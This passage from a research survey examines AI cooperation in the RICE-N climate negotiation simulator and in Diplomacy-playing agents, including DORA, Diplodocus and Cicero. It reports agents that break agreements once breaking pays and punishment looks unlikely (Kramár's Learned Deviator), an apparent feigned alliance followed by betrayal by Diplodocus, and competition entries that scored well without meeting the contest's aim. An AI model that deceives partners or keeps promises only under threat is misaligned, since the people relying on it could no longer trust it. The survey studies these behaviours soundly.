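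Renting and colleagues object to masks because nobody can force a state to honour an agreement. They would prefer other regions to make breaking it unattractive. Masks can be reasonable when researchers want to study bargaining separately from compliance, since a protocol that can't produce good agreements when they are binding is unlikely to do so when they are not. But a protocol that succeeds with masks could still fail without them.

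Masks also have a less obvious effect on the results. Renting and colleagues found that Bilateral Negotiation performed better after one training episode than after extensive training. They explain that each region is party to about 54 offers and is bound by the highest one accepted, so at least one offer is likely to demand a large cut.

The numbers are easy to check. Suppose untrained regions choose levels from 0 to 9 at random and accept half of their offers. The chance that a given offer is accepted and sets level 9 for a particular region is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance that at least one of 54 does so is

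1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.94.

94% of the time, a region acting at random would have to cut its emissions by 90%. A trained region can learn to avoid this by making modest offers and rejecting ambitious ones. A large cut in emissions could therefore mean either that the regions had negotiated well or that they had not yet learned to reject ambitious offers.

### The 2025 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the two protocols with a baseline without negotiation, using several mitigation strategies. All the regions shared one neural network, which received different information for each region, so they could behave differently even though they learned together. The researchers trained the network with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method closely related to the A3C algorithm used in the Melting Pot experiments.

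The researchers report that Bilateral Negotiation and Basic Club both significantly reduced the rise in temperature, with a minor drop in production. The regions also shared the cost of cutting emissions more equally than without negotiation. The two protocols led to materially different climate and economic outcomes from the same starting economy. The survey adds that a club with border tariffs sustained itself in the configurations that the researchers tested.

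The comparison with no negotiation is useful but not very demanding if agreements are binding. A binding commitment sets a minimum for a region's cuts but no maximum, so emissions fall at least somewhat, almost automatically, once regions accept any substantial offer. A baseline in which regions made and accepted offers at random would show how much of the improvement came from learning to negotiate. Renting and colleagues' result suggests that, at least in the earlier version, this baseline would have been hard to beat.

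The result on sharing costs needs care because equal shares can be unfair. If a poor region and a rich one each give up 2% of consumption, then under the reward formula above with α = 2, a poor region that consumes 2 units per person loses 25 times as much reward per person as a rich one that consumes 50. According to the survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that a uniform border tariff can work like a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology with them.

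Zhang and colleagues say the simulation explores negotiation strategies more realistically than predictions that assume countries follow a prescribed plan. That claim is fair as far as the agents' incentives go, but how far the results apply to real negotiations depends on the rest of the model, which other researchers examined closely when they competed to improve it.

### The competition

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, ran a competition called AI for Global Climate Cooperation around the 2022 version. Teams submitted negotiation protocols and analyses of international frameworks based on RICE-N or modified versions of it. One track scored protocols on a climate index and an economic index, and another was for criticism of the simulation.

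Renting and colleagues entered both tracks. They submitted three variations of Bilateral Negotiation to the scored track, each trained for only one episode. The regions negotiated over saving in one, emissions in another and both in the third. In all three, the masks turned nearly random offers into high commitments.

They acknowledged that this was not in the spirit of the competition, but the organisers had said in a workshop that the track's aim was purely to optimise scores. As with the hand-written programs in the Melting Pot contest, entrants could score well without doing what the contest was meant to encourage. The Melting Pot entrants still earned their points with agents that responded to one another, whereas the RICE-N entries would have scored worse if their agents had learned more.

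The competition's more lasting results were Basic Club, which became one of the two protocols in the 2025 paper, and a detailed account of the simulation's flaws. Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar worked on that account and also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

### Tariffs that did not hurt their targets

In the 2022 version, regions could try to pressure one another by charging tariffs or importing less. Renting and colleagues tested whether either method worked.

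In the first experiment, all the regions took the same fixed actions for a whole simulation. The experiment covered all 100,000 combinations of five kinds of action with ten levels each. When the climate index was plotted against the economic index, the results fell on only 100 points, one for each combination of mitigation and saving levels. Imports, exports and tariffs had no visible effect on either index.

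Next, the researchers trained regions without negotiation for 100,000 episodes and singled out one region at a time. All the other regions either charged it a fixed tariff at level 5, 7 or 9, charged it nothing, or behaved as they had learned to. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times and adjusted for differences in how much regions normally earn. The singled-out region did about equally well in every condition.

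In a further test with high levels of trade, maximum tariffs again had no effect on the regions that faced them. The regions that imposed the tariffs lost between 0.02% and 6.50% of their reward.

The cause was how the model counted exports. Suppose region B exports 10 units to region A, which charges a 20% tariff. A's consumers receive the equivalent of 8 units, so A is worse off. B gives up 10 units with or without the tariff, and its reward doesn't depend on how much of the shipment A consumes.

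Importing less from a region also failed to punish it. The region benefited, because exports reduced what it could consume at home and its imports did not make up for the loss. When Renting and colleagues stopped all trade, every region's reward rose, by between 1% and 2,322%. The largest figures may not mean much, since a percentage change can be enormous when the original reward is close to zero.

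A climate club would fail because of these faults. In the example with 27 regions, the tariff costs outsiders nothing, so they are 8 points better off not cutting emissions, however many members the club has. Renting and colleagues concluded that regions had no leverage in negotiations, and that any apparent learning probably came from random behaviour, favourable masks or both. They suggested charging exporters for goods that tariffs keep from consumers, and giving importing regions their tariff revenue, which the simulation calculated but did not use.

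The 2025 finding that a club sustained itself is evidence that tariffs can support cooperation only if tariffs in that version of RICE-N hurt their targets. Otherwise, the club's stability would have to come from something else, such as binding commitments. Before interpreting the club's behavior, researchers could check this with Renting and colleagues' experiment, charging one region a fixed tariff and seeing whether its reward falls.

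### Damage, time and the cost of cutting

Climate damage gave the regions little reason to act. In Renting and colleagues' simulations, it reduced output by about 8.5% when no region cut emissions. When they extended the simulation to 200 and then 300 years, the damage rose to about 13% and 22%, but regions trained without a negotiation protocol mitigated at the same rates as before.

The regions may have cut emissions very little because the damage was too small, but free riding would produce the same result. A region that bears the whole cost of a cut and gets a small share of the benefit may do nothing even when the total damage is large. Training a single agent to control all the regions would help distinguish these explanations. If that agent cut emissions heavily when the separate regions did not, the problem would be cooperation. If it also cut very little, the model would hardly contain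 a climate dilemma.

Part of the problem comes from DICE, whose damage function implies that 5°C of warming would reduce GDP by only about 5%. Renting and colleagues consider this implausible. They mention alternatives that allow for catastrophic losses or estimate damage from historical data, and they also suggest a large penalty when the temperature passes a threshold. A threshold would change regions' incentives as well as the amount of damage, because a region has a much stronger reason to cut emissions if its cut might decide whether the world crosses the threshold.

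The end of the simulation is also artificial. A region that emits carbon in the last step never experiences the resulting warming, much as a player in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma never faces retaliation. Running the simulation for longer only delays this problem.

The model also makes the cost of cutting emissions depend only on the current mitigation rate, so a region in effect pays for the same wind farms again every five years. In reality, much of the cost comes during construction. Paying the full cost at every step gives regions a reason to wait if they expect technology to become cheaper. If they instead paid mainly when they changed their energy system, cutting early would make later cuts cheaper. Renting and colleagues point out that regions could then negotiate over how quickly to change, which is closer to real targets such as halving emissions by 2030.

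Other researchers have built more detailed models. The survey describes one called JUSTICE, from *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies*, which takes its economics from the 57-region RICE50+ and simulates the climate with a separate emulator called FAIR. But all the regions in JUSTICE share a team reward, with one part for lower temperatures and another for global output. The researchers trained policies with one hundred weightings of these two goals and kept those that no other policy beat on both. This helps show what regions could achieve together, but not whether they would cooperate, since no region can gain by making the others worse off.

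### The choice of learning algorithm

How the agents learn may affect whether a protocol seems to work. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) recommended improving both the reinforcement learning method and the model. According to the survey, the 2025 paper presents a set of outcomes under different protocols without claiming that they are Nash equilibria or any other particular kind of equilibrium.

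The survey gives reasons for caution about the whole field. In most of the economic simulations it covers, "convergence" means only that further training stopped changing the agents' policies. Results can also depend heavily on training settings. In one model of workers, firms and a government, agents that learned independently developed no interesting behaviour until the researchers introduced the different groups in stages.

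In RICE-N, emissions could therefore be low because the agents have not found a profitable way to free ride. One could check this by freezing the policies of 26 regions and training the last one from scratch. If the new policy earns much more by cutting emissions less, the agreement was not stable. When commitments are binding, the region should be free to reject or renegotiate its agreements in this test. Otherwise the mask would block it from cutting less than it agreed to, and the test would not show whether it would gain by doing so. Repeating the experiment with other algorithms would show whether the two protocols still rank in the same order.

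### Conditional commitments and domestic politics

Heitzig and colleagues propose mutually conditional commitments, in which a region binds itself to cut emissions if enough others do. This addresses the fear of being the only region to cut. According to the survey, the commitments are meant to make participation more stable.

In the invented example, suppose every region promises to cut only if all 27 do. A region that refuses cancels the whole arrangement and gives up 44 points, so each has a strong reason to agree. But one stubborn region can block everyone. A lower threshold avoids this but brings back some free riding. If exactly ten regions promise to cut on the condition that ten do, each gets 10 points, and none wants to withdraw because the other nine would then stop too. But the 17 regions outside the agreement get 20 points each, so every region would rather be outside it.

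Conditional commitments also have to be binding, because once all the regions have promised and the agreement has taken effect, each would still save 8 points by secretly not cutting emissions. RICE-N's masks can make commitments binding more easily than international law can.

Heitzig and colleagues also suggested adding social factors to the simulation and representing groups other than national governments within each region. A region in RICE-N is a single decision-maker rewarded for consumption per person over a century. A real government may lose an election, or face a coal industry that would bear most of the cost of an agreement that benefits the country. Its negotiators also need terms that their parliament will approve. These pressures could make cooperation harder, but they could also help, for example if voters want stronger action than the government's economic interests would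 justify.

### Testing institutions and testing agents

Melting Pot compares agents, while RICE-N is better suited to comparing institutions, meaning the rules under which agents make and carry out agreements. If emissions fall when the same kind of learner moves from no negotiation to Basic Club, the rules caused the drop, and the agents may be just as selfish as before.

This is useful to test because governments can change the terms of a treaty more easily than what other countries want. But the evidence has different limits from Melting Pot's. The regions share one network and train together under each protocol, so a region could do well in Basic Club and still fail to reach an agreement with regions from another training run.

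Researchers can also let a learning agent choose the rules. In the AI Economist, an earlier project described in the survey, one agent set taxes while others worked, traded and paid them. In one version, the learned taxes scored 8% higher than those from a standard economic formula on a welfare measure that gave poorer agents more weight. The highly skilled agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. Heitzig and colleagues suggested adding a planner or recommender to RICE-N to help regions coordinate. Such a planner would need agents that can find loopholes like this one. Otherwise, it might choose rules that work only on agents too unskilled to exploit them.

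Language models could also control the regions. They already play a much simpler game about preventing a shared disaster, which a later section covers. To separate the effects of the models from those of the protocol in RICE-N, researchers would have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

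## Diplomacy without negotiation: self-play with two and with seven players

While RICE-N's simulator can enforce agreements, players of no-press Diplomacy can't even propose one, because the rules forbid messages. They can cooperate only through the orders they give their units.

### Orders and support

The Diplomacy board has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. The seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) each start with three or four centres and one army or fleet per centre. A power wins by controlling 18 centres.

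Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. On each turn, all players secretly and simultaneously order each of their units to hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit nearby. Fleets can also carry armies across water. After the fall turn, each power builds or removes units to match the number of centres it controls, so when a power captures a rival's centre, it usually gains a unit and the rival loses one.

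All units are equally strong. An attack or a defence has a strength of 1, plus 1 for each supporting unit. The attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence, so a tie leaves the units where they are.

Suppose France has armies in Burgundy and the Ruhr and wants to take Munich from Germany. Germany has armies in Munich and Berlin, Austria has one in Tyrol, and Italy has one in Venice. Each row of the table adds one order to those above it.

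| Order | Attack | Defence | Result in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France attacks from Burgundy** | 1 | 1 | Germany stays |
| **France's army in the Ruhr supports the attack** | 2 | 1 | France takes it |
| **Germany's army in Berlin supports Munich** | 2 | 2 | Germany stays |
| **Austria's army in Tyrol supports France** | 3 | 2 | France takes it |
| **Italy attacks Tyrol from Venice** | 2 | 2 | Germany stays |

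Italy's attack fails to take Tyrol, but it stops the Austrian army from supporting France.

Neighbours start with similar numbers of units and can often block each other, so an attack usually needs help from a third power. Players can support anyone's units, but they may gain little from it. Austria, for example, wins no centre by helping France and ends up with a larger French force next to Tyrol. Support also has no effect if the orders don't match, as when Austria supports an attack from the Ruhr but France attacks from Burgundy.

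If nobody reaches 18 centres, the remaining players can agree to a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each power's number of centres, *C*:

score of power *i* = *Cᵢ*² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

Under the squared score, three surviving powers with 15, 10 and 9 centres would get about 55%, 25% and 20%. If the largest took one centre from the second largest, its score would rise to 61%. Another common system gives all survivors equal shares (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*), so taking that centre would gain the largest power nothing. An agent that learns from the squared score therefore has more reason to turn on an ally.

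### Why two-player self-play has a guarantee

Self-play has produced very strong agents for chess and Go, partly because the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, unlike those of the driving game. To see why, suppose one training run finds an equilibrium with strategy *s*₁ for player one and *t*₁ for player two, and a second run on the same game finds an equilibrium with *s*₂ and *t*₂. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be player one's expected scores in the two equilibria.

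In the first equilibrium, *t*₁ is player two's best reply to *s*₁. Because the game is zero-sum, that is also the reply that hurts player one most, so *s*₁ earns at least *v*₁ against any opponent. In the same way, *t*₂ holds any opponent to at most *v*₂. If *u* is player one's expected score when strategies from different runs meet, then

*v*₁ ≤ *u*(*s*₁, *t*₂) ≤ *v*₂ and *v*₂ ≤ *u*(*s*₂, *t*₁) ≤ *v*₁.

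Both can be true only if all four numbers are equal. A strategy therefore does at least as well against a new opponent as against the one it trained with. In a game where neither side has an advantage, it will not lose on average to anyone, including people whose style of play did not appear in training.

With three players, Germany's best reply may no longer be the worst one for France, so the argument fails. Suppose France and Germany can take a Russian centre if one attacks and the other supports. They then gain 1 point each and Russia loses 2. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. Russia has no choice to make. Each cell below gives the payoffs to France, Germany and Russia.

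| | Germany attacks | Germany supports |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |
| **France supports** | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |

One training run might settle on France attacking and Germany supporting, and another on the reverse. Both are equilibria. But if we pair France from the first run with Germany from the second, both attack and get nothing. The other mixed pair does no better, because both support. More training would not help, since each agent already plays perfectly with its own partner. If a single player controlled both France and Germany, this problem would not arise.

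The learning method may not reach an equilibrium in the first place. Gray and colleagues' agent, SearchBot, uses regret matching, a procedure that repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have done better so far. With more than two players, this is guaranteed to reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. An agent that uses regret matching can still play well without a stronger guarantee. SearchBot, which started from a network that imitated human players, averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, where an average player gets 14.3%, and ranked in the top 2% on a popular Diplomacy website.

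### DORA with two players and with seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested whether self-play could master the game without human examples. Their agent, DORA, has one neural network that proposes promising orders for each player and another that estimates how good a position is. On each turn, DORA uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, plays its own orders from that equilibrium, and trains both networks on the result. It also tries small changes to good orders in case the first network has missed better ones.

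DORA was first trained on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the usual map and 18 centres needed to win. This version keeps the enormous number of possible orders but removes alliances. Five of its leading players, including the one ranked first on the website, played 26 games against DORA after practising as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in DORA's own random choices.

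DORA played at a superhuman level but had not found an exact equilibrium. An agent trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games, or 86% when DORA searched more widely for good orders during play.

For the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another, then reversed the arrangement. DipNet is Paquette and colleagues' network that imitates human players. The "human-started agent" learned through self-play like DORA, but began with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training. The percentages are average scores under the squared system, though the paper sometimes calls them win rates. Equally good agents would score 14.3%.

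| Other agent | One DORA among six of the other | One of the other among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| **SearchBot** | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| **Human-started agent** | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| **DORA from another training run** | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA did better than DipNet both when one DORA played among six DipNets and when one DipNet played among six DORAs, so the difference could be due to strength alone. Strength alone can't explain the SearchBot results, because a single SearchBot did worse than average among six DORAs, and so did a single DORA among six SearchBots. If either agent were stronger, it should have done well when it was the only one of its kind.

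The last row is the most striking because the two kinds of agent were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in the random numbers used. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run had settled into a different equilibrium, as in the example with France and Germany. Six agents that share a convention can coordinate their attacks, while the seventh supports moves that the others don't make.

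### Other explanations for the seven-player results

DORA may also have been a weaker player in the larger game. To save computing time, the researchers gave it smaller networks and ran the first part of its training without the search for new orders. In a separate test, adding this search in a short final stage of training raised an agent's score against six SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%. DORA therefore probably struggled against SearchBot partly because it had never found some good orders.

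The human-started agent, however, did worse with partners that played like people as its training went on. Among six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. More self-play should have made it a better player, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for its results.

Another possibility is that DORA misjudged unfamiliar positions. Its networks had learned only from positions that its own copies reached, and games with six SearchBots would reach different ones. It could then choose bad orders even when no coordination was necessary. This would be closer to the overfitting to training partners seen in Melting Pot than to a clash between two equally good conventions. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, and both may be true.

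### Keeping the agent close to human play

If people already share conventions, an agent that will play with people can start from theirs. Simply beginning with human games isn't enough, because self-play gradually moves the agent away from them. A method called piKL instead penalises the agent throughout for departing from a fixed policy that imitates people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the objective as

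adjusted reward = *u*(π) − λ × *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the agent's policy, *u*(π) is its expected score given how the others play, and τ is the policy that imitates people. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when the agent often chooses orders that people rarely choose. The weight λ sets how much this matters. The best policy under this objective chooses each set of orders *a* with a probability proportional to

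τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from those orders.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B has an expected score of 0.25 and A only 0.20.

| Penalty weight λ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the agent chooses B** | 10% | 15% | 94% | Almost 100% |

With a large λ, the agent plays like a person, and with a small one it picks the order with the higher score. The penalty is much larger for orders that people almost never give. If people chose B only once in a million times and A otherwise, then at λ = 0.1, B would need a score 1.38 higher than A's to be as likely as A, and a complete victory is worth only 1.

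In self-play, the penalty applies to all seven players. If people usually attack Munich from Burgundy and support the attack from the Ruhr, the penalty encourages the agent's copies to keep doing so. The agent also learns the value of an alliance assuming that its partners will keep behaving roughly as people do.

A large penalty for everyone would preserve human mistakes as well as human conventions. The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, therefore treats the players as a mixture of types with different penalty weights. During a game, it considers weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 when predicting what everyone will do, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with a weight of 0.0001. This lets it expect human habits from other players without having to follow them itself.

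The proof that this method converges to an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. The evidence for using it with seven players is experimental.

### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games, 50 per agent, with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different penalty weights. A third, BRBot, had learned the best response to opponents that always imitate people.

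| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the power each participant played. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games.

Diplodocus clearly played at an expert level, but the margins of error are too large to show that it was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. BRBot's result suggests that an agent can do quite well just by learning to beat a good model of human play. Diplodocus had a clearer advantage in a much larger set of games between programs, scoring 28% to 29% compared with BRBot's 18%. However, five of the eight programs in the regular pool of opponents used versions of Diplodocus's planning method, which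 may have favored it.

DORA performed slightly below average, though the same method had beaten leading experts at the two-player game. Three expert players who reviewed its games without knowing which agent they were watching thought it cooperated badly. One noticed that DORA, playing as Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, as an agent might if it had learned to rely on different partners. Another saw easily avoidable blunders even when DORA was working alone, so mismatched conventions were probably not its only problem.

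### DipLLM and later work

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent no-press agent, built on a language model. The agent chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given, which breaks an enormous choice into a series of small ones. The researchers had DipNet play games, used piKL to estimate the value of different orders, and trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, to favour the better ones.

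Each game put one agent against six copies of another, with both drawn from a pool of five agents. DipLLM averaged 23.0%. Cicero, which was built for Diplomacy with negotiation but played here without messages, averaged 20.8%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. All of them played without looking ahead, which saves time but removes a major part of how Cicero and DORA normally choose orders. Xu and colleagues also ran games in which Cicero looked ahead and DipLLM did not, and report that DipLLM still won more than its one-seventh share.

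DipLLM did even better against general-purpose language models. It scored 60.7% in a group where o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn strong play from relatively little game data. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because all DipLLM's opponents were programs. DipLLM's training also relied on a network that imitates people, so the experiment does not show that a language model can discover human conventions without examples. Changing the map can make remembered openings less useful. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this by having seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play a similar game set in ancient China.

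### What moves can reveal about cooperation

An alliance can be visible on the board even when players can't talk. Two neighbours may leave their shared border undefended, or one may support the other's attack at the right time. Players can also use an order purely as a signal. Xu and colleagues give the example of Russia supporting an impossible English move from Paris to London. The support has no effect, but England can see from it that Russia is friendly.

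Counting supports alone would be a poor measure of cooperation. One expert who reviewed the tournament games said that BRBot signalled to all the other powers at once, which is much like signalling to none. A better measure would count the supports that matched a real move or protected a unit under attack, and check whether the two powers kept helping each other afterwards. Even then, experienced players may disagree. The three experts rated Diplodocus-Low's ability to cooperate as "pretty good", "poor" and "good", although each had watched a different set of games.

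Scores can't settle such disagreements, since betrayal can also raise a player's score. The tournament also kept everyone anonymous, so players couldn't use an agent's reputation from earlier games to decide whether to trust it.

A game described in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, shows how hard it is to judge intentions from moves. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, was playing Austria, and Diplodocus was playing Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players would normally take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which are of little use against Austria, and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer of alliance and began working with Diplodocus, but when he left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

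This is one player's recollection, and it doesn't show whether Diplodocus had planned the attack or changed course when an opening appeared. On some turns its moves would have looked the same either way. One tournament reviewer thought Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, which could produce such a reversal without any long-term plan to deceive. Players can't make promises in no-press games, so Diplodocus broke none, and these games can't test whether an agent keeps its promises.

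## Diplomacy with negotiation: promises, betrayal and winning

In press Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before they write their orders. They can plan a joint attack, pass on what a third player told them or agree to leave a border undefended. Unlike RICE-N's simulator, which can enforce agreements, the rules of Diplomacy leave players free to break them, so researchers can compare what agents promise with what they do.

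A win is less clear evidence of cooperation. Suppose France and Germany have been allies all game and hold 12 centres each, while Russia holds the other 10. Under the squared score, a draw gives France about 37%. If France can instead take six centres from Germany, it reaches 18 and wins outright, scoring 100%. So France does best by cooperating with Germany for most of the game and betraying it near the end.

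### Whether good players are good cooperators

Arguably, they are. A power rarely gets far without help. To get it, a player has to find plans that benefit both sides, explain them, predict whether its partner will follow them and persuade the partner that it will follow them too. Diplomats negotiating a treaty need the same skills. A player who often lies also finds it harder to get help later in the game.

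Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Welfare Diplomacy*. They expect a skilled player to put much of its effort into deceiving others and spoiling their plans, because the seven players can't all gain at once. Cooperation can also harm those outside it, as when companies agree to fix prices and their customers pay more.

A strong Diplomacy player has shown that it can cooperate when cooperation benefits it. Researchers can't tell from its score whether it would keep an agreement when it could gain more by breaking it, so they also have to record the agreements.

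### Contracts that agents can break

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, replaced conversation with formal contracts, which made agreements easy to record. They started with no-press agents trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning, kept the agents' neural networks fixed, and added a procedure for agreeing on the next turn's orders.

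In one version, agents could only make peace contracts. If two agents both proposed peace, they agreed not to enter each other's provinces or centres, or help anyone else do so. In the other version, a contract listed every order that both agents would give. Each agent could propose one contract to each of the others, then choose a single contract from all those it had sent or received. A contract took effect only if both sides chose it, so an agent that proposed one-sided deals was likely to end up with no contract.

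To compare contracts, an agent simulates the next turn and estimates how each contract would change both sides' chances of winning. It prefers the one with the largest value of

(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) × (*uⱼ* − *dⱼ*),

where *uᵢ* and *uⱼ* are the two agents' chances with the contract and *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* their chances without it. This rule is called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose both agents have a 14% chance without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 21% and 15% scores 7 × 1 = 7, and one that raises both to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agents prefer the second contract, although the first adds more to their combined chances.

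The researchers first made contracts binding, then let some agents break them.

| Agent | What it does with contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline Negotiator** | Keeps them all | Wins up to 2.49 times as often as agents that can't negotiate |
| **Conditional Deviator** | Assumes its partner will comply and gives whatever orders are then best for itself | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
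| **Binary Negotiator** | Keeps them, but makes no more deals with an agent that has broken one | Removes or greatly reduces the deviators' advantage |
| **Sanctioning Agent** | Keeps them, but tries to hurt an agent that has broken one | Beats deviators when most players are Sanctioning Agents |
| **Learned Deviator** | Keeps them until breaking one looks both profitable and safe | Wins 1.0% to 1.7% more often than Sanctioning Agents |

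The figure of 2.49 comes from the version with complete lists of orders. Peace contracts gave an advantage of at most 56%. In both versions, negotiators gained more when more of the other players could negotiate.

A Sanctioning Agent chooses the orders that maximize its own chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one set of orders would give it a 20% chance and the offender 15%, and another would give it 18% and the offender 8%. It chooses the second set, which lowers its own chance by 2 points and the offender's by 7, because 18 − 8 is more than 20 − 15.

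The Learned Deviator decides when to break a contract using two thresholds, one for how much it would gain and one for how strongly the other players could still retaliate. When the researchers tuned these thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents, the threat of retaliation meant that the best settings led it to keep at least 99.7% of its contracts. In the games where it did break one, it waited until turn 82 of 101 on average with peace contracts, and it won just over half of those games.

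This is an encouraging result about punishment, but an agent that keeps 99.7% of its contracts isn't necessarily trustworthy. The Learned Deviator keeps them only while punishment is still a threat, like a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who defects in the last round. Since one betrayal can decide a game, it may matter more which promises an agent breaks than what share of them.

Kramár and colleagues also found that a population of Sanctioning Agents isn't completely stable, since agents may stop punishing if it hurts their own results too much. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might help, because a reputation would last beyond a single game.

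The formal contracts made the experiment easier than ordinary negotiation because an agent could always tell from another agent's orders whether it had broken a contract. People playing Diplomacy write things like "I should be able to help you next year", and may honestly disagree later about what they promised.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero, which Meta introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), negotiates with people in ordinary English. It combines a language model with a planning system similar to the one in Diplodocus. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

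During a negotiation, Cicero repeats these steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and its conversations. It starts from a model of what people usually do after such conversations, then uses piKL to shift the prediction towards orders that would benefit each player.
2. It chooses its own best orders given these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that don't fit what it has been discussing.
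3. It combines its planned orders with orders it would like the recipient of its next message to give. It considers only orders that the recipient seems likely to choose, and picks the ones that help Cicero most. Together, the two sets of orders are called an *intent*.
4. The language model writes possible messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

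Cicero updates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers with hostility, Cicero attacks Edinburgh instead. If England also asks Cicero to give up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

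To learn how messages relate to intents, the language model needed examples labelled with the orders each message was about. The researchers couldn't simply use the orders players gave afterwards, because people lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained a separate model to infer the intended orders, using only cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful. This helped keep Cicero's messages close to its plans. Experts checked messages from 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with the plan before any filtering, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the intent nor the state of the board.

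Cicero then played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The other players didn't know that one of them was a program, and nothing in their messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

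### How much the messages helped

A player can do well in Diplomacy by negotiating skilfully or giving better orders, and Cicero's league scores don't separate the two. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. Only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent normal messages, only messages about moves and alliances, or random messages from old games.

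The messages made little difference. Even in the best condition, they added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

This seems to conflict with the large advantage that Kramár and colleagues' negotiators had over silent agents. One likely reason for the difference is that the negotiators agreed on exact orders and then had to follow them, while Cicero's messages weren't binding. Another is that copies of Cicero, all trained to expect human-like play, may coordinate fairly well without talking. The 180 games therefore don't show that messages are useless with people, who can hold a grudge or refuse to help someone who never writes.

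Some evidence from human games suggests that talking does matter. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more centres that year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. It is also unclear whether talking caused the gains, because players who are doing well may have more allies to talk to.

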